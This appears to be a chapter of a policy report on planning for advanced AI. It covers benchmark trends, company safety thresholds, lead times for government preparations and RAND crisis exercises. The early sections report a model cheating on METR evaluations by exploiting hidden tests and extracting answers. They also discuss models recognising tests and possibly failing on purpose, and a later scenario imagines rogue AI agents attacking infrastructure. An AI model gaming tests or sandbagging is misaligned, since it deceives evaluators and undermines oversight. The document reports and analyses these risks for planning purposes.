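Benchmarks also become less reliable as models improve. METR's January 2026 task suite had 31 tasks that took people eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 soon solved some of the hardest tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the model's time horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. AI evaluators have to replace their task suites every year or so, whereas flood planners can use the same tide gauge for a century. Evaluators can keep tracking the trend across suites by testing several of the same models on both the old and the new one.

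AI systems can also distort measurements of their progress by cheating on the tests. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. The model put exploits in its submissions to expose hidden tests, and extracted source code that revealed an expected answer. According to METR (2026), the measured time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated these attempts.

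A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Such a remark does not show that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The problem is less serious for measures of ability, because a model cannot solve a hard task just by recognising that it is a test. But it could fail on purpose, so a high score is more trustworthy than a low one.

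Companies have reasons to distort the numbers they report. Rapid progress attracts investors and alarms regulators, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was examining it. Companies also control which models outsiders can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that if METR's graph showed only public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The acceleration is clear once the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models. A planner who follows only public benchmarks gets less warning, because a company can use a model for research months before releasing it.

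METR is the closest thing to an independent monitor. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors, but nobody else can check METR's reasoning without that evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal teams likewise had to approve METR's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let a public body see the full evidence. Regular access under the law would be more useful for a signpost, because planners need repeated readings.

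### Company thresholds as triggers

AI companies have set their own triggers in frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company names a dangerous capability, describes how it will test for it, and promises particular safeguards if a model reaches it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as effective internal triggers, with named decision-makers and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards.

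In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger filters to keep it from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable signpost when a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard.

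Companies can also loosen their triggers. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mengesha describes a similar provision in a proposal by Anthropic, and notes that it is conditional and transparent, but that it relaxes a commitment rather than limiting harm. Such provisions also make a trigger least dependable in a close race, when outsiders would most want to rely on it.

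The threshold for AI-assisted research has been the most disputed. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had cited a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it poor evidence. In November, METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

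Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the technical report on Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with acknowledged uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both judgements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of research. An early warning is also meant to let people act on expectations. But outsiders could not have predicted the date from the published evidence, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 the same week, so crossing the threshold did not stop it from releasing new models.

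A trigger can protect a particular model quickly but hardly reduce the total amount of training, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, and it moved work on the model to more secure computers without waiting for confirmation. In the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. Governments should not count on company thresholds to slow AI research unless the promised response limits total computing power.

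### Public tracking

Mengesha identifies two further weaknesses in company triggers. Each trigger covers one type of hazard, so a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory might not activate any of them. Outsiders may also know the threshold without knowing how the company would decide what to do. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their planned responses to specified scenarios, including the threshold for acting and the resources they had committed. They could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

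No such registry exists, but some organisations track the signposts. appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a regularly updated German outlook for European decision-makers, considers three speeds of progress over 36 months. The 6 August 2026 edition assigned a probability of 5 percent to a plateau, 50 percent to continued progress at the recent pace, and 45 percent to accelerated progress. The institute gathers news with AI-based methods, and its experts review the results. The outlook also lists 33 measures and marks which ones are worth taking at any speed and which are worth taking only if progress continues or accelerates.

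The outlook connects forecasts to actions, which most scenario reports do not. Its probabilities are harder to use as triggers, because two readers could disagree about which observation should raise a probability from 45 to 60 percent, and the institute does not say at what probability a conditional measure should begin. The August edition came out before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mengesha warns that without steady funding and staff, live indicators become periodic check-ins that give no early warning. With a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, even a quarterly review could miss most of a doubling.

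## Hedges for an AI strategy

Four preparations matter for many AI strategies: emergency legal powers, secured data centres, trained government staff, and an agreed line of communication with a rival state. Governments have made similar preparations for other purposes, and the time those took is a rough guide to lead times, which planners can compare with how much warning signposts might give.

Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND point out that national security leaders seldom choose their crises. The attacks of September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American administration's foreign policy. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive, and want leaders to work out practical steps now, including some that seem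 infeasible or unnecessary today.

### Lead times from past efforts

Emergency powers can pass quickly if somebody has already drafted them. Britain's Coronavirus Act went through Parliament in six days in March 2020, partly because officials had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic after an exercise in 2016. Writing a law from scratch usually takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the first duties on developers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. A short emergency bill would be quicker. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks, but its members had little time to consider the powers they were granting.

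An AI bill also has to define when its powers apply. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests specifying in advance the thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and giving companies incentives to respond once they cross a threshold.

Governments might want secured data centres to protect models from theft, or to run dangerous tests on AI agents without letting them escape. Installing the computers can be quick. In 2024 the company xAI set up 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. A high-security site takes longer. The US National Security Agency's Utah Data Center took about four and a half years from its announcement in 2009 to its completion in 2014. Construction began in January 2011, and electrical failures delayed the opening. A smaller or converted site might take less time.

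The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. It had £100 million and could hire people who already understood the technology. Training such people takes longer. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

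The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the two countries' defence ministries took until 2008 to set up a direct telephone line. Even with a line, either side can refuse to talk. China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

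The table compares these lead times with two possible warning periods. Planners might have five years of warning if progress is slow, but only one if it is fast, since Cotra's extrapolation of accelerating progress reaches superintelligence within a year.

| Preparation | Past effort | Lead time | Ready after one year's warning? | Ready after five years' warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law already drafted | Coronavirus Act | 6 days in Parliament | Yes | Yes |
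| Law written from nothing | EU AI Act | Over 4 years | No | Yes |
| Secured data centre | Utah Data Center | About 4½ years | No | Barely |
| Government testing team | UK AI Safety Institute | 13 months | Just too late | Yes |
| Line between rivals | US–Soviet hotline | 10 months | Barely | Yes |
| Line between rivals | US–China defence line | 7 years | No | No |

Each figure comes from a single case, so a real effort could easily take half as long or twice as long. The time before work starts also counts. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the European Union prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task, starting with a report that should ideally take six months. If Europe waited for a signpost that gave a year's warning, the report alone would use up half of it.

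### Steps that cannot wait

By this comparison, a government that wants secured data centres has to start work on them before any signpost appears. It should also draft its emergency law, recruit its first testers and open talks with rivals by then, because a year's warning leaves little or no time to spare for these. Passing the law, enlarging the testing team and filling the data centres with the latest chips can wait until a signpost appears.

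Working backwards from the earliest plausible date leads to the same conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, gives a 10 percent chance that AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive by about 2027. Ord gives a 10 percent chance that a slightly different kind of AI will arrive within three years, one that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. If planners treat a 10 percent chance as plausible, then under either forecast they must immediately start any preparation that takes more than three years. The two forecasters' median dates are 2030 and 2038, but this decision does not depend on who is right.

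A hedge still has to be worth the money. A government unsure whether to build a data centre could choose a site, reserve a power connection and complete the security design. This would cost a fraction of the full project and shorten the wait if the government later decided to build.

Governments could also try to lengthen the warning time. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's Plan A would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. This shaping action would give governments time to complete every slow hedge. But the plan depends on a verified agreement between the United States and China, which may take longer to negotiate than any of the hedges would take to prepare.

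### Short timelines or broad ones

People who want to reduce the risks of AI disagree about how much of their effort should assume that transformative AI will arrive soon. Ord proposes spreading the effort across many dates, because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and most of them are individually unsure. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, puts the chance that it arrives during the current American presidential term at only 28 percent, with 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for later ones. Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring almost two-thirds of his forecast.

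If AI arrives late, the world will have changed. Ord suggests that by 2035 today's leading companies may have collapsed, and that American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Work tailored to the politics of 2026 may then be useless, while projects that take years could have produced results. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and that there is a one in five chance transformative AI comes sooner, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years would still find it their best option about half the time after allowing for AI.

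The book example depends heavily on the forecast. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a book begun in 2026 would probably come too late. Forecasts have also shortened, with the average on the forecasting site Metaculus falling from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that several participants in its discussions of AGI saw shortening forecasts as a reason to take precautions early. A shift that large is also a reason to distrust any precise date, as Ord does.

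Others accept a broad range of dates and still think most people should concentrate on the early ones. They argue that work that prepares for early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, but the reverse is less often true. A method for stopping agents from escaping a test would be as useful in 2035 as in 2028, whereas a doctorate begun now would contribute little by 2028. This view assumes that urgent work does little harm if AI is far away. Critics doubt that, because AI companies have used the prospect of imminent AI to justify pushing ahead themselves.

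The two sides also disagree about *leverage*, which Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines as the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a given time. The note is rough and offered with less confidence than usual. Leverage may be higher if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and each one matters more, or if AI comes late, because a new organisation or research field has time to grow. People who care mainly about improving the future beyond preventing an AI takeover have another reason to value later dates if they think those dates offer more chances to do so.

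Suppose that if AI arrives within five years, work planned for a late arrival will be 10 percent as useful as work planned for an early one. The table shows how many times as much leverage an early arrival must offer as a late one to make planning for the early arrival the better choice.

| Chance of arrival within five years | Early-arrival work is 70% as useful as late-arrival work if AI comes late | Early-arrival work is 40% as useful |
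|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With Ord's 20 percent, people who agree about when AI is likely to arrive can reasonably disagree about what to do. At 50 percent, planning for an early arrival is better unless the same effort would accomplish considerably more if AI comes late.

The comparison also depends on how neglected each option is, because the first few people to work on something usually achieve more than the next few hundred. Ord thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for an early arrival, but that specialists in AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more. He also accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work today.

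Dividing the work resolves part of the dispute. Delaney suggests in *What timelines to act on* that people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines and school students on longer ones, even if they all make the same forecast. A government can likewise have its testers focus on the next two years and fund university courses for the next ten. Ord's argument is strongest for such a portfolio and weaker as advice to an official who could draft an emergency bill this year.

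### What players lacked on the day after AGI

RAND has looked for missing preparations by simulating crises. Girven, who works on RAND's Day After AGI exercises, reports 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. In a typical exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing members of a National Security Council committee who advise the president on a crisis 12 to 18 months away.

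*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The first problem was working out who had launched the attack. If it was China, players thought the United States should prepare to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, which would be hard to do while also preparing to pre-empt Chinese action. Players in every run wanted a faster way to analyse and attribute such attacks, and many noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies.

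They also lacked a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, which would require arrangements with the companies that make and operate them. All four groups wanted backups for critical infrastructure and a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. One group realised that the agents might have compromised ordinary communications, so officials would need a separate secure system. The players' discussions pointed to five playbooks:

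- messages to guide the public
- diplomatic channels for rapid international cooperation
- a targeted shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure
- continued AI research during a cyberattack, to develop defences
- rules of engagement for novel threats such as a rogue AI

Players thought some measures were worthwhile no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These measures suit a crisis with little warning because officials can act before they have worked out who was responsible.

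Other scenarios revealed different needs. In Two Moonshots, China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have achieved AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025, *Infinite Potential*) ran this scenario six times, and players needed a way to check such technical claims. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026, *Infinite Potential*) ran ten exercises about an AI-designed virus. The 119 participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Both needs are for signposts, so an exercise about responses can also expose weaknesses in step 3 of assumption-based planning.

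These exercises are good for revealing gaps. An official who has to choose between confronting China and asking for its help will notice the missing back channel more readily than someone reading a list of precautions. Repeating a scenario also shows which gaps different groups notice independently, though four runs is a small sample. Even if only half of all such groups would ask for a particular capability, all four would ask for it one time in 16.

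The exercises cannot show how likely a crisis is, because RAND's researchers wrote the rogue agents into the scenario. They also cannot show that a requested capability would work, since the players only discuss their responses. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, whose choices may differ from those of a real cabinet under pressure. The resulting list also has no prices, so, like the Army's modernisation list without a budget, it does not show what the players would have given up to pay for any item.

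Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution, to see whether they help. Organizers would learn even more by randomly assigning groups to play with or without these capabilities, and by letting the players' first decisions change what happens next.

### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

Some American strategies depend on the United States reaching AGI before China. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a hedge that does not require winning or slowing the race. The United States would develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons and make its own AI industry harder to disrupt. The proposal draws on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike does not have to fire on an uncertain warning.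 Similarly, a country that can withstand a rival's AI breakthrough does not have to attack because it suspects one is near.

The strategy would fail if the first country to reach AGI gained an advantage that no preparation could withstand. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives reasons to doubt that AGI would provide such an advantage against nuclear weapons. A defender can hide missiles, use decoys, move launchers at random and keep backup ways of delivering a bomb, while an attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. Fearon worries more about individuals using AGI to make deadly pathogens. Protecting data centres from rivals would do little to prevent that, so the strategy has to cover more than the AI industry.

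In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States improves its intelligence on AI, keeps up with the leading developers, and protects society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. This is an alternative to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Mazarr objects that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that there is no clear threshold for attacking. The threat could therefore leave both sides on constant alert and prone to misreading the evidence.

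Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small, uneven steps. If it came suddenly, a country might not finish dispersing and protecting its data centres in time, which is a reason to begin early, and the investment would have other uses. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries compete over the benefits of AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, so resilience can be an advantage even if no rival attacks.

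### Preparations that look like racing

A hedge can provoke the danger it is meant to reduce. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a state might attack a rival's AI projects if its leaders believed, rightly or wrongly, that the rival was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. If the United States built a heavily guarded data centre to test dangerous models safely, it would look from outside much like one for developing military AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same collection that inspectors could not easily resolve the doubt. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors with enough access to tell them apart would also learn military and commercial secrets.

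RAND's usual advice for provocative hedges is to prepare them in secret or wait for a signpost. Neither suits a large data centre, which is hard to hide and takes years to build. Secrecy may also be harmful in itself. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period in which states cannot judge each other's capabilities or intentions, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that fast competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. A government could adopt the transparency Kreps favours without the speed, by announcing what a facility is for and inviting rivals to discuss the dangers it will study.

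Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military systems recognisable through verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. A group of leading states and companies would enforce these standards. Such markings might make a civilian testing centre less alarming to rivals, but only if rivals trusted them and could check them.

Nuclear hedges could be more dangerous. Fearon considers a country that fears AI could take over its missiles in flight. The country could program the missiles on isolated computers before launch and cut off all later contact. This would protect them from hackers, but nobody could redirect or recall them after a mistaken launch.

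The players in Two Moonshots faced a similar trade-off. Predd and colleagues report that players who believed in a strong first-mover advantage took more seriously options that would speed up American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. These players also favoured aggressive responses that would bypass normal government procedures. Bypassing those procedures removes one chance to notice how a rival might interpret the responses.

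Of the four preparations, trained testers and a line of communication are the least likely to provoke a rival, and the line can help explain the others. An emergency law that lets a government pause dangerous training is unlikely to alarm China, but one that lets it take over companies' computers for national security might. The secured data centre is the most likely to look like racing, so a government should open the line before it starts building the centre.

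### Modelling an AI strategy

Robust decision making could in principle test all these hedges together, but nobody appears to have published a full analysis of an AI strategy that uses this method. Researchers have produced scenarios, forecasts and simpler models. RAND applied game theory to the AI race between the United States and China and found that it could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Such a model shows which beliefs about costs and benefits would put the two countries in that dilemma, but it includes only two players and a simple choice between speed and restraint, so it cannot show whether a testing team will be ready or a company will obey an emergency order.

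Software can already run thousands of futures, and planners can list the uncertainties and possible policies. The difficulty is modeling how these affect one another. Engineers can calculate when a wall on the Thames will fail, but nobody has well-tested equations for how much AI speeds up AI research or how China would respond to an American law. People also disagree about which outcomes to measure. Some players in Two Moonshots worried most about falling behind China, and others about threats to humanity, so they would rank the same results differently.

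One unknown relationship, such as how a rival reacts to a project, can greatly change the results of a simulation. Suppose dangerous AI could arrive at any time from 1 to 15 years from now, and analysts spread their simulated futures evenly over that range. A data centre that takes four and a half years to build, started today, is ready in time in 75 percent of the futures. If a rival sees the construction and speeds up, so that AI arrives in four-fifths of the time it would otherwise have taken, the figure drops to 67 percent. If the rival's reaction halves the time, it drops to 43 percent.

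A model could also become outdated within a year. One that assumed frontier training would keep needing more computation would have proved wrong when Kaplan disclosed how little most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used. If several governments adapted the same model, they would all inherit its blind spots.

Narrower models would be easier to defend. An agency could vary the warning time, the hiring rate and the time needed for security clearances to find the conditions in which its testing team would not be ready. It can measure the last two from its own records, and it would not have to predict how superintelligence will behave. The results would give it specific hiring deadlines, which it could revise whenever the signposts changed.
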